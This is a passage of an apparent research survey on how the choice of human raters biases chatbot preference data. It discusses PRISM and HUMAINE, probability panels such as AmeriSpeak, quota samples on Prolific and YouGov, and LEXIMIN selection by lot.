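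Some of this movement is probably due to chance. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 participants from the whole group, the scores of the top ten models were so noisy that no model clearly led. PRISM's regional categories include only 118 people in Africa and 60 in Asia, so a change of seven places in either region is weak evidence that people there have different preferences. The US group, with 338 people, provides stronger evidence, but its reported change is smaller.

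The subject of the conversation also affected the ranking. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and poorly in open conversations, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. PRISM's participants chose their own prompts, and their choices varied by age and region. Older participants talked about elections and travel more than younger ones did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. When raters write the prompts, a skewed pool therefore skews both the prompts and the judgments of the answers.

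Kirk and colleagues limited this problem by including only participants who had equal numbers of each type of conversation. They also found that people from different backgrounds often asked nearly the same thing. One cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People still disagreed about the answers when the prompts were the same, so the choice of topic does not explain all the disagreement in PRISM.

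The researchers also applied their ranking method to data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM than in the Arena data, and some open models ranked much higher. Arena visitors are a different set of people from PRISM participants, but they also have different reasons for taking part and ask more about coding and other practical tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to who the raters are.

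### Letting a sample choose a model for everyone

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a small group picks one model for a whole population. Using the US participants, they repeatedly drew a sample, found the model that the sample rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited everyone. They measured this by the model's average rating and by how often people would choose it from the replies to their opening message.

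Four of the sampling schemes drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the full US group, which Prolific had matched to census data on age, gender and ethnicity. Three others each drew 100 people from a single subgroup, either men, white people or people aged 45 and over. For each scheme, the researchers examined the results for the whole US group and separately for non-male participants, non-white participants and those under 45.

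Using larger samples from the full group led to the choice of better models for the whole group. Samples of 100 men led to worse choices than samples of 100 people drawn from the full group. Choosing a model using a sample from only one group tended to produce a worse result for people outside it.

The white-only samples were an exception in that they appeared to choose models that suited the full US group better than mixed samples of the same size did. However, non-white participants were worse off with those choices.

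Kirk and colleagues do not establish why this happened, but random error could produce it. Suppose 70% of the population is white. White people rate model X 4 points higher than model Y on average, and everyone else rates Y 5 points higher than X, so X leads by 1.3 points overall. If the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 30 points, the average difference across 100 people has a standard error of 3 points. X would then score higher in only about 67% of mixed samples, because its lead is smaller than the standard error. In white-only samples, where its expected lead is 4 points, X would score higher about 91% of the time. White-only samples would therefore identify the model with the higher overall average more reliably, because they exclude the people who prefer Y on average.

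This advantage would disappear with enough raters, since a large mixed sample would almost always pick X too. It also depends on the majority's favourite being the best model overall. If everyone else preferred Y by 10 points instead of 5, Y would have the higher average. The white-only sample would then usually pick the wrong model, and a larger sample would make this error more likely. The developer can't know which case applies without asking the people who were left out.

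The result shows that a population-wide average is a poor test of whether a sample was fair. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that leaving out non-white raters had improved the choice. Reporting results for each group separately would show which groups were worse off, but this requires enough raters in each group.

No sampling method could have satisfied everyone with a single model. Even the model that US participants chose most often had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four offered. These results all come from 2023 models whose replies were limited to about 50 words, and they depend on which 21 models were available. They are better evidence that the choice of raters can matter than of how much it matters for current models.

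### Do demographics predict what people prefer?

Several studies have found that age, gender and ethnicity are poor predictors of individual judgments. If these traits tell us almost nothing about what a person prefers, a rater pool with the wrong mix of them might do little harm.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 US raters judged whether texts were intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive in tone. They trained a language model to predict each person's ratings, sometimes adding the rater's age, gender, race and education, and sometimes a unique rater ID. For raters whose other judgments were in the training data, demographic details improved the predictions, and the ID improved them much more. For raters the model had never seen, demographic details made almost no difference.

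The researchers then found that the demographic details had seemed to help because they identified individual raters. The improvement was concentrated among raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, and the model had learned how those particular people rate. There was no consistent improvement for combinations that many raters shared.

An earlier paper, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), found a similar result for judgments of toxic comments. Adding parts to a model for each demographic group did not significantly improve its predictions of individual ratings. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

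*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared demographics with value profiles as predictors of a person's ratings. A value profile is a short account, written by a language model from some of the person's past ratings, of the values that might explain them. A second model used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers measured how much each kind of information reduced the prediction loss, which has the same form as the loss for training a reward model. Value profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the past ratings. Demographics usually gave a small, statistically insignificant improvement.

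The exception was a survey of Americans' opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive. Profiles and demographics together generally gave the best predictions, so demographics can add information that a profile misses. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite contrary evidence, including a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings. They note that a rater's identity seems to matter most when the text concerns that identity, as when LGBTQ raters judge homophobic comments.

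Most of this research is about labels such as offensiveness, not preferences between chatbot answers. Sorensen and colleagues used only one chat dataset, PRISM, and with about 8,000 ratings its results were too noisy for firm conclusions. But HUMAINE, a later comparison of chatbots, found that people of different ages preferred different models.

A trait can also be nearly useless for predicting individual preferences and still cause a large error in the estimated average. In the age example, the best guess without knowing anything about a person is that they prefer B, which is right 53% of the time. Knowing their age raises this only to 59%. Age accounts for about 4% of the variance in preferences and reduces the average prediction loss by about 3%, so it would look like a weak predictor in a study like the ones above. Yet the pool's age mix moves the estimate by 8.8 points and reverses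 the result, because the ratio of older to younger people is 17 times too low in the pool, and the small differences in older people's preferences all shift the estimate in the same direction.

Despite this reply, the objection still matters when groups differ little. If the three age groups preferred A at rates of 50%, 48% and 45%, the same badly skewed pool would be wrong by only 1.8 points, and a developer would gain little by correcting it. Whether demographic balance is worth paying for depends on how large the gaps between groups are on the questions the developer asks. A study that reports only how well it predicted individuals' preferences does not show how large those gaps are.

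If values and habits shape people's preferences more than age or gender does, they may also influence who signs up for rating work. A pool matched on age, gender and ethnicity could then still be badly biased, as the Census Bureau's vaccine estimates were even after adjustment for education and race. The fact that demographics predict preferences weakly is therefore a better reason to doubt demographic matching than to dismiss selection bias.

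### Selection after recruitment

People who join the pool can still be missing from the dataset. Some ignore the invitation to a task, some quit halfway, and developers remove others for poor work. Bradley and colleagues point out that bias at one stage can spoil the final result even if every other stage is sound. The formula at the start of this section applies to each stage, with the probability of staying in the data in place of the probability of taking part.

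Removing inconsistent raters, a common form of quality control, flipped 18.6% of the majority harm verdicts in the analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues. This happened because those raters were more permissive, rather than randomly wrong in both directions. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Keeping only the more consistent half would raise the average harm rating by half that gap, or 6.6 points.

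Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters, a realistic number for this work. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters reversed it on 11.

The filter can remove a bias or create one, depending on whether the inconsistent ratings were careless or sincere. A rater who moves the slider at random will average about 50. If careful raters consider most of the prompts quite harmful, careless raters will look permissive without holding permissive views, and removing them makes the average more accurate. But if the permissive raters meant what they said, the filter removes one side of a real disagreement.

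This is hard to settle because of how the researchers measured inconsistency. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and checked how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. A rater who carefully distinguishes a mild question about self-harm from an extreme one will score as less consistent than a rater who considers every prompt about self-harm dangerous, even though the first rater may be paying more attention. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, which is a fairer test because a change in rating can't reflect a difference between prompts.

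Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether race, gender, age, education, income, politics and other traits predicted inconsistency among 97 raters, to see whether filtering out inconsistent raters would exclude some groups more than others. They found only small effects, with an estimated effect of zero for age, and concluded that inconsistency is not confined to particular groups.

Women's inconsistency scores were 0.044 higher than those of other raters, which could be due to chance, since the standard error was 0.024. But the difference is large relative to the spread of raters' underlying scores, which had a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the 0.044 estimate is correct and the scores follow a bell curve, a filter that removes the less consistent half of a pool with equal numbers of women and men would remove roughly 60% of the women and 40% of the men. The study, with 97 people, was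 too small to rule out a difference of this size.

Uneven removal does the most damage to groups that are already small. If a quality filter removed 10% of the youngest raters in the age example, 20% of the middle group and 40% of the oldest, the pool's support for A would barely change, rising from 56.3% to 56.8%. But a pool of 1,000 that began with 50 people aged 55 and over would have only 30 left to represent more than a third of the population. A developer can check for this by comparing the demographics and preferred answers of the people a filter removes with those of the people it keeps.

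## Probability samples and recruited panels

A developer could correct for selection bias if it knew each person's chance of joining the rater pool, but nobody knows those chances on a crowdwork platform. Probability sampling solves this problem by setting the chances in advance. Researchers draw people at random from a sampling frame, giving each person in it a known inclusion probability above zero. These probabilities can be unequal.

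### Weighting by the inclusion probability

Suppose a town has 500 homes with one adult and 500 with two. A researcher draws 100 of the 1,000 addresses at random and questions one randomly chosen adult at each. Someone who lives alone has a 1 in 10 chance of being selected, while someone who shares a home has a 1 in 20 chance. If 30% of the people living alone and 60% of the others prefer a cautious answer, the true level of support for it in the town is 50%, or 750 of 1,500 adults.

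On average, the sample contains 50 people from each type of home. Of these, 15 people living alone and 30 of the others prefer the cautious answer, so the raw estimate is 45%. To correct it, the researcher weights each person by 1 divided by their inclusion probability, so people living alone get a weight of 10 and the others get a weight of 20. The weighted total is $15 \times 10 + 30 \times 20 = 750$, which is the true number of people who prefer the cautious answer.

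This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952:

$$\hat{Y} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $S$ is the sample, $\pi_i$ is the probability that person $i$ is included in it, and $y_i$ is 1 if the person prefers the cautious answer and 0 otherwise. Each sampled person counts $1/\pi_i$ times, so person $i$'s average contribution across all possible samples is $\pi_i \times y_i/\pi_i = y_i$. These averages add up to the true number of people in the population who prefer the cautious answer, whatever the pattern of preferences.

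The weights use household size only because it affected the chance of selection, so the researcher doesn't need to know that people living alone like blunt answers. The weights would work equally well if preferences depended on religion or on something nobody had recorded. Adjusting a volunteer sample for age or education works only if those traits account for the differences in preferences between volunteers and the rest of the population.

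Random error and coverage error remain, and the method assumes that everyone selected takes part.

### How NORC built AmeriSpeak

Drawing a new random sample for every study is slow and expensive, so survey organizations recruit probability panels that they can survey repeatedly. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, began building one called AmeriSpeak in 2014. According to its *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025), NORC has recruited more than 85,000 people aged 13 and over and can still invite more than 70,000 of them to take surveys.

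Most members of NORC's panel come from a frame that NORC built after the 2010 census. NORC divided the country into 1,917 areas and selected 126, including the 38 largest. Within these it selected 1,514 smaller segments and listed the homes in them from the postal service's address file. In 123 segments where the file was inadequate, staff listed homes in person. The frame has almost 3 million households and represents over 97% of the US household population. NORC also draws directly from the postal file, partly because the main frame has no addresses in Alaska, Iowa, North Dakota or Wyoming.

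NORC then draws addresses at random but gives some a higher chance of selection. Since 2021 it has used consumer data to predict which homes contain someone from a group the panel lacks, such as young adults, Spanish speakers and people with no education beyond high school. The unequal chances don't bias the results, because each household's starting weight is the inverse of its selection probability.

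NORC mails selected households postcards and a recruitment package, and telephones those whose numbers it can find. About 6% join at this stage. NORC then picks roughly one in five of the remaining households at random, offers them a larger reward, and usually sends interviewers to their doors. About 28% of these households join.

These rates imply that for every 10,000 addresses, 600 households join at first. NORC follows up 1,880 of the other 9,400, and about 526 of them join. Each of these stands for five households, so the panel represents $600 + 5 \times 526$, or about 3,230 of the original 10,000. That is a weighted recruitment rate of 32%, although only 11% of the addresses join. NORC reports 32.9% for the years with a full follow-up, and 24.4% across all years.

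People who join during the follow-up tend to be more conservative, attend church more often and know less about science than those who join at first. If churchgoers are more likely to want traditional answers from a chatbot, a panel recruited only by post and telephone would understate the demand for such answers.

Members can answer online or by telephone. About 5% choose the telephone, including people who have no internet access or are uncomfortable using the internet. Members receive two or three invitations a month. For a typical study, NORC draws a new random sample from the panel within 48 groups defined by age, sex, education, and race or ethnicity. It divides each person's panel weight by their chance of selection for that study, then adjusts for people who do not respond.

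### Other panels and their response rates

Ipsos, which conducted the most accurate of the three vaccine surveys, runs KnowledgePanel. According to *A protocol for chronic pain outcome measurement enhancement*, the panel has more than 55,000 members recruited by address and provides computers and internet access to those who lack them.

The Dutch LISS panel began in 2007 with about 5,000 households. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) puts its annual losses at about 10%. At that rate, 59% of the original members would remain after five years, so LISS recruits new members from the national population registers every two years.

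A panel's cumulative response rate combines losses at each stage, from recruitment to the individual survey. For AmeriSpeak surveys it is typically 12–18%. NORC, which runs AmeriSpeak, adopted the industry standard in 2025 and has since excluded losses from members leaving the panel, although it argues that the standard should include them. Three panels in a 2021 Pew Research Center test had rates of 1.4%, 3% and 7%, but these rates include losses from members leaving, so they are not directly comparable with AmeriSpeak's.

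### Accuracy against known figures

Pew's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023) is the most useful comparison of probability panels with opt-in samples. The researchers gave the same questionnaire to about 5,000 US adults from each of three probability panels and three opt-in sources. The opt-in samples had quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and education, and the researchers weighted all six samples in the same way. They compared the results with 28 official figures on subjects such as employment, health, family and voting.

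For each question, Mercer and Lau averaged the gaps between the survey's percentages and the official ones, ignoring whether the survey was too high or too low. They then averaged across questions. The subgroup figures use the 25 questions that had official subgroup data.

| Group | Probability panels: average error (points) | Opt-in samples: average error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| All adults | 2.6 | 5.8 |
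| Aged 18–29 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Hispanic | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Black, non-Hispanic | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| High school education or less | 3.6 | 6.8 |

The panels had similar overall errors, from 2.3 to 3.0 points, while the opt-in samples had errors from 5.0 to 6.4 points. The difference was largest for young and Hispanic adults. Among people aged 65 and over, the opt-in samples had an average error of 2.6 points, close to that of the panels.

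Mercer and Lau attribute much of the opt-in error to people who answered "yes" regardless of the question. The recruited panels' advantage therefore comes partly from more truthful answers, and it may differ in size for preference comparisons, where there is no "yes" to choose. A rater who picks between two answers at random pulls the estimate towards 50%, which has little effect when opinion is evenly split.

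The panels did much worse on one question, turnout in the 2020 presidential election. All three overestimated it by 8 or 9 points, even after adjustments for voter registration and volunteering. Two of the opt-in samples came within 1 point of the official figure, and the third was 3 points too high. People who join a panel and keep answering its surveys seem to be unusually engaged in civic life.

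Later evidence is more mixed. *The Need for a Recurring Large-Scale Benchmarking Survey* (Enns, Barry and colleagues, 2024) analysed a survey of 19,820 people around the 2022 US midterm elections. The survey combined a probability panel, random samples of addresses and telephone numbers, and several opt-in sources. Republicans won 51.4% of the two-party vote for the House of Representatives. The weighted estimates were 51.2% from the probability samples and 48.8% from the opt-in samples. But the opt-in samples were somewhat closer than the probability samples to the official number of births since 2012. Enns co-founded Verasight, a survey company, and so has a commercial interest in the question.

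In *Comparing the Accuracy of Univariate, Bivariate, and Multivariate Estimates*, Rohr, Silber and Felderer (2025) found that opt-in surveys were clearly less accurate than probability surveys for single percentages. The difference was smaller for relationships between variables, such as how an opinion varies with age. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who use opt-in raters, because reward models mostly learn relationships between the features of an answer and the chance that raters choose it. But the Bradley–Terry gap between two particular answers depends on the percentage of raters who prefer each, which is the kind of estimate where opt-in surveys did worst.

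Probability panels can also be inaccurate. In *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels*, Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar (2026) combined 44 studies containing 1,897 comparisons between panel estimates and outside figures. They measured each error as a percentage of the true value, so an estimate of 12% for a true share of 10% is a 20% error. The median error was 12%, but a few extreme cases raised the average to 23%. Errors averaged about 42% for highly sensitive subjects such as drug use and racism.

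These relative errors are not comparable with Pew's percentage-point errors, because a 2-point error is 40% of a true share of 5% but only 4% of a true share of 50%. The analysis also has no opt-in comparison group, so it can't show which kind of sample is better. It does suggest that developers should expect larger errors when asking a panel about sensitive conversations than about, for example, writing style.

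### Does a low response rate cancel the benefit?

The main objection to probability panels is that most of the people selected never take part. NORC knows the chance that it will select a given address, but not the chance that the people there will join and answer. Person $i$'s inclusion probability is therefore $\pi_i \phi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the known probability of being selected and $\phi_i$ is the unknown probability of responding if selected. Weighting by $1/\pi_i$ removes the bias from selection but not the bias from non-response. The size of the non-response bias is given by the formula for bias in a volunteer pool, with $\phi_i$ replacing the chance of joining. Ivanovska and colleagues note that online surveys with single-digit response rates start to resemble non-probability ones. Verasight calls probability sampling "no longer an informative data quality heuristic".

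As in a volunteer pool, the bias depends only on the groups' relative response rates, so a low overall response rate doesn't necessarily cause a large bias. Suppose half of adults are enthusiastic about AI, and 60% of the enthusiasts prefer answer A, compared with 40% of everyone else. True support for A is 50%. If enthusiasts are twice as likely to respond, they make up two-thirds of the respondents, and the estimate is 53.3%. The error is the same whether the two groups respond at rates of 2% and 1% or 80% and 40%.

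A very high response rate limits how large the error can be. If 90% of people responded overall, the most unequal possible rates would be 100% for enthusiasts and 80% for everyone else, and the estimate could be no higher than 51.1%. A panel's cumulative response rate of 3% does not limit the error in this way, so the panel's accuracy depends on whether responding is related to the preferences being measured.

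Pew's results suggest that for most subjects the relationship is weak, at least after weighting. The panels with response rates of 1.4%, 3% and 7% had average errors of 2.3, 3.0 and 2.5 points, respectively. Three panels are too few to show that response rates don't matter, but all three were about twice as accurate as the opt-in samples despite losing at least 93% of the people they first selected.

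There are several possible reasons. Nobody can join a probability panel by searching for paid surveys, so members are less likely to be habitual survey takers. Panels can try harder to recruit reluctant households, as NORC does with its visits. They also know the address of everyone they selected, which gives them some information about those who refused.

This defence fails for turnout because civic engagement affects both whether people vote and whether they join a panel, and the usual adjustments didn't remove the resulting bias. Surveys of preferences about AI could be biased in the same way if interest in AI affects who responds. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people how likely they would be to join a survey panel in which humans and AI work together. Those who were likely to join scored 3.63 on a measure of positive attitudes to AI, compared with 3.13 for those who were unlikely to. The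 likely joiners were also more often men and leaned further to the right. These are stated intentions, and few ordinary surveys mention AI in the invitation, but the results suggest that recruiting people specifically for AI research attracts those who are more positive about AI.

A standing panel reduces this risk because its members join before anyone mentions AI, so interest in AI can affect only whether they accept a particular invitation. On AmeriSpeak, 40–70% of invited members usually accept. The panel operator also has earlier answers from the members who decline. If it had already asked everyone about their attitudes to AI, it could check whether enthusiasts were more likely to accept and adjust the weights if they were. A crowdwork platform could make the same check on its own members, but not on people who never joined.

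### Whether preference work fits a panel

Panels usually run short surveys, while preference studies often ask much more of each person. *Baseline Exposure to Common Data Visualization Types Among the U.S. Adult Population* (2026), a fairly typical AmeriSpeak study, put 16 items to 1,168 respondents. The counts in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) imply that PRISM's participants each held about six conversations and rated about 22 first replies, besides writing the prompts. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a Prolific experiment on how chatbots influence people's choices, the median participant took an hour.

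Longer tasks may reduce answer quality as well as the number of people who accept. Eckman and colleagues cite research showing that respondents take more shortcuts as surveys get longer. NORC refuses to run surveys it thinks would give its members a poor experience, which could rule out long sessions and perhaps some judgments of disturbing content.

For estimating what a population prefers, a short task is not much of a disadvantage. If $n$ people each make $k$ comparisons on randomly assigned prompts from a large set, the standard error is roughly

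$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}}$$

where $\sigma_r$ measures how much people differ in their overall tendency to choose one type of answer, and $\sigma_w$ how much each person's choices vary from one comparison to the next. With an evenly split question and $\sigma_r$ at 20 percentage points, $\sigma_w$ is about 46. Before any loss of precision from weighting, 10,000 comparisons then give these standard errors:

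| People | Comparisons per person | Standard error (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.8 |

Raising the number of comparisons per person from 10 to 50 in the larger sample would require five times the work and reduce the error only from 0.8 to 0.7 points. Ten comparisons of short answers would fit in an ordinary panel survey, but conversations take longer. Those in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* averaged three minutes, so ten would take half an hour, not counting the time participants need to answer questions about them.

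Training data are harder to collect this way because a reward model needs many comparisons. Community Alignment's raters made about 65 comparisons each. At ten per person, a dataset of that size would require more than 23,000 people. At AmeriSpeak's usual participation rates, NORC would have to invite between 33,000 and 58,000 people, which is at least close to half of the members it can reach. The price per respondent is also much higher than on a crowdwork platform. It is therefore more realistic to collect most training comparisons elsewhere and use a smaller panel sample to measure and correct their bias. NORC already sells a service that combines AmeriSpeak samples with opt-in ones.

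Developers could also survey the same panel members repeatedly. Six surveys of ten comparisons each would collect almost as many judgments per person as Community Alignment did, though some members would miss a round. Repeating a few comparisons in later rounds would help separate stable preferences from non-attitudes. Crowdwork platforms can re-invite people too, but panels are designed for it, and LISS has followed some members for many years.

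Telephone respondents are a smaller problem. Comparing two long texts by ear is hard, so a preference study might have to exclude these respondents. In the data visualization study, they accounted for 3.7% of AmeriSpeak's weighted representation. If their support for an answer were 20 points lower than everyone else's, excluding them would raise the overall estimate by about 0.7 points. KnowledgePanel avoids most of this problem by giving offline members a computer.

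### Evidence from AI studies

No known study has used a probability panel to compare AI answers. The closest is *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), a small test of an AI telephone interviewer on 104 members of the SSRS Opinion Panel, 70 of whom answered at least one call. The participants did not choose between answers.

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also used LISS to test whether AI can imitate respondents, in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* They gave language models panel members' backgrounds and earlier answers, then asked them to predict later ones. On the panel's regular questionnaires, the best method matched about 54% of individual answers, compared with 48% for a model without personal information. The results were worst for subjective questions and unusual patterns of answers, so simulated panel members are a poor substitute for real ones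 when the aim is to measure disagreement.

The largest demographically controlled preference studies have used opt-in participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, which recruited 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States through Prolific to compare 28 models. The researchers divided recruitment into 22 groups based on location, age, ethnicity and politics. The sample is large enough to compare many of these groups, but it can't show whether Prolific's members prefer the same answers as people of the same age, ethnicity and politics who never joined.

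A direct test would give the same comparisons to a probability panel and a crowdwork pool, then weight both samples to the same population. With 1,000 people in each sample and ten comparisons per person, the difference between the two estimates would have a standard error of about 1.1 points before any loss of precision from weighting. That is precise enough to detect a bias as large as the one in the age example, but differences of 1 or 2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

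## Quota samples from volunteer pools

The largest preference studies that control who takes part have recruited volunteers and used quotas or similar methods. In a quota sample, the researcher sets a number of places for each group and accepts whoever is available until each group is full. To give 1,000 raters the age mix of US adults in the earlier example, a developer would open 300 places for people aged 18–34, 330 for those aged 35–54 and 370 for those aged 55 and over. This requires only a pool of volunteers and census figures, with no sampling frame or random selection.

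### What quotas leave open

Quotas set each group's share of the sample, but people still decide for themselves whether to volunteer. The formula for selection bias therefore applies within each group:

$$\text{error} = \sum_g W_g\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_g(\pi, y)}{\bar{\pi}_g}$$

Here $W_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population, $\bar{\pi}_g$ is the average chance that its members take part, and the covariance is taken over the group's members. As before, the error disappears if volunteers and non-volunteers in each group have the same preferences.

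That condition is hard to meet for older raters on a crowdwork platform. In the invented pool, only 5% of raters are 55 or over. If the pool has 10,000 members, the developer needs 370 of the 500 older members but only 300 of the 7,000 in the youngest group. The quota for older raters will fill last, and the developer will have to accept almost anyone who qualifies. The next study will recruit many of the same older raters, so repeating the study won't average out their peculiarities.

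A 70-year-old who does paid tasks on a laptop is probably more comfortable with software than most people of that age. This may not matter for every question. In Mercer and Lau's comparison, opt-in respondents aged 65 and over were about as accurate as probability panels on subjects such as work, health and family. Comfort with software seems more likely to affect how someone wants a chatbot to behave.

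Quotas can even increase the error, because they give a small and unusual group of volunteers much more influence. In the example, 35% of all older people and 47% of all adults prefer answer A. The table shows what happens if more than 35% of the older volunteers prefer A.

| Older volunteers who prefer A | Estimate from the whole pool | Estimate with age quotas |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 35% | 56% | 47% |
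| 50% | 57% | 53% |
| 75% | 58% | 62% |

Quotas raise the older volunteers' share of the sample from 5% to 37%. In this example, they reduce the error unless more than 62.5% of the older volunteers prefer A. A developer can't tell from the pool's data alone whether the quotas reduced the error.

### Why pollsters turned to random selection

A sample chosen to match a population on some characteristics may still differ from it on others. In the 1920s, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani wanted to keep a sample of the records from Italy's 1921 census. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample's averages matched the national ones on seven characteristics, but the sample differed widely from the country in other respects. Jerzy Neyman cited their sample in his 1934 paper as evidence against choosing a sample by hand to match known figures. He recommended dividing the population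 into groups and selecting at random within each, which doesn't require the researcher to know how the matched characteristics relate to what is being measured.

American pollsters kept using quotas for another decade. Their interviewers had to find set numbers of people by characteristics such as sex, age and economic status, but could choose whom to approach. In 1948 the three best-known polls all predicted that Thomas Dewey would win the presidential election, and Harry Truman won by more than 4 points. A committee of social scientists found that the polls were wrong because the pollsters had stopped interviewing too early and misjudged undecided voters, and because their interviewers had questioned too many educated people. Gallup's polls had also overstated Republican support in the three previous elections, but Franklin Roosevelt won by enough that they still predicted the winner.

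Most pollsters then moved towards random selection. In online quota samples, volunteers decide for themselves whether to sign up, which is no more random than having interviewers choose the respondents.

### What "representative" means on Prolific and YouGov

Prolific sells "representative samples" of the United States and the United Kingdom. When Kirk and colleagues used them in 2023, Prolific set quotas for age, gender and ethnicity from simplified census figures and required at least 300 participants per country. If a group's places filled too slowly, as sometimes happened with people over 65, Prolific gave the remaining places to other groups.

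A sample can match the census on each trait separately without matching it on combinations of traits. If half of a sample are women and half are over 55, it could still consist entirely of older men and younger women. Kirk and colleagues note that Prolific did not match combinations of traits to the census. A small sample couldn't match them exactly anyway, because census proportions can require a fraction of a person, such as 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24 in a sample of 300.

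Prolific has since added more controls. According to the company's own review of the year, *Prolific in 2025* (Sinha, 2025), researchers can match the regional distribution of the US or UK population and set separate quotas for up to 120 groups. More groups give finer control, but 1,000 raters spread over 120 groups would average about eight per group.

YouGov, which recruited participants for the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues, is known for a different method called sample matching. It first draws a random target sample from a high-quality source, such as a large government survey that records people's age, gender, race and education. For each person in that sample, it finds the most similar member of its volunteer panel and uses that member's answers instead. In practice, YouGov usually interviews more panel members than it needs, keeps the closest matches and weights them.

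If the target sample includes a 68-year-old Black woman without a degree, YouGov looks for a panel member who resembles her on all those traits together. This matching reproduces combinations of traits that separate quotas can miss. But the respondents are still volunteers, so matching, like quotas, assumes that they answer as non-volunteers with the same traits would.

### How PRISM recruited its participants

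A quota sample can miss its targets. For PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, Kirk and colleagues ordered two representative samples from Prolific, each of 300 people, but ended up with 386 in the United States and 341 in the United Kingdom. Cyberattacks had interrupted some participants, and Prolific filled their places before they returned to finish. The researchers kept and paid both the original participants and their replacements.

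They then compared the samples with recent census data, using the 297 US and 283 UK participants who had given the necessary details and completed equal numbers of each type of conversation. The UK sample was fairly close to the census but had too few people over 65. The US sample had too many white and middle-aged people and too few in a combined category that was mostly Hispanic.

Kirk and colleagues tried to correct this by selecting people again in census proportions, but some combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, such as Asian women aged 45 to 54, had no one to select. The corrected samples had 230 people in the United States and 243 in the United Kingdom, and every combination was within about 7 percentage points of its target. Dropping 67 people from the US sample would raise the margin of error on an evenly split question from 5.7 to 6.5 points, even if the remaining participants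 were a random sample.

Outside the United States and the United Kingdom, the researchers aimed for similar numbers of participants from each world region. Participants had to speak fluent English, use a laptop or desktop computer and live in the country where they were born, according to their Prolific profiles. About 100,600 Prolific members met the language and residence conditions, and 69% of them were in those two countries. All 6,584 in Africa were in South Africa. To keep the largest national pools from dominating, the researchers ran separate studies for most countries, offered no more than 100 places in each and balanced the numbers of men and women where they could.

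PRISM's quotas spread participants across more countries but gave eligible pool members very different chances of taking part. New Zealand supplied 77 participants from 389 eligible members, while Portugal supplied 7 from 3,284, so an eligible member in New Zealand was about 90 times as likely to take part as one in Portugal. PRISM's overall averages therefore don't describe any real population. Its regional results can also cover less of a region than their labels suggest, since 91 of the 118 participants born in Africa were born in South Africa.

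PRISM's quotas did not cover experience with AI. More than three-quarters of the participants said they had used a language model directly, only a year after the release of ChatGPT. If experienced users prefer different answers than other people of the same age, gender and ethnicity do, the quotas would not correct for the difference.

### Selection by lot under quotas

When more people volunteer than a study needs, the researcher must decide which of them to accept. Organizers of citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to advise on public policy, face the same decision. They invite thousands of randomly chosen people, of whom typically 2–5% agree to take part, and then select members from these volunteers to meet quotas for traits such as age, gender and education.

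Older selection methods usually added people one at a time, avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. They could find a valid assembly, but they did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) proposed first choosing a lottery over valid assemblies, then drawing one assembly from it. Its algorithm, LEXIMIN, looks for the lottery that makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on.

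For example, a pool of seven volunteers might contain three younger men (Adam, Ben and Carl), one younger woman (Dina), one older man (Evan) and two older women (Fay and Gina). The organizer needs two people, one man and one woman, with one of them younger and the other older. Seven pairs meet these quotas. Six combine a younger man with an older woman, and the other is Dina and Evan.

1. The algorithm starts with a few valid pairs, for example Adam and Fay, Ben and Gina, and Dina and Evan. Carl is in none of them, so the lowest chance is zero.
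2. It searches for a valid pair that would raise the lowest chance and adds Carl and Fay. If each of the four pairs has a 25% chance, everyone has at least 25%.
3. It checks whether another pair could raise this minimum. None can, because Adam, Ben, Carl and Dina compete for the single younger place. Their chances add up to 100%, so they can't all be above 25%.
4. It keeps the minimum and looks for anyone whose chance can still rise. Evan can't go above 25% because he can only serve with Dina. Gina can, so the algorithm adds Carl and Gina, and splits Carl's 25% equally between his two pairs.
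5. The organizer draws one pair at random using these probabilities.

The table compares the result with a simpler lottery in which all seven valid pairs are equally likely.

| Volunteer | All valid pairs equally likely | After step 3 | Final LEXIMIN lottery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adam, Ben and Carl (each) | 28.6% | 25% | 25% |
| Dina | 14.3% | 25% | 25% |
| Evan | 14.3% | 25% | 25% |
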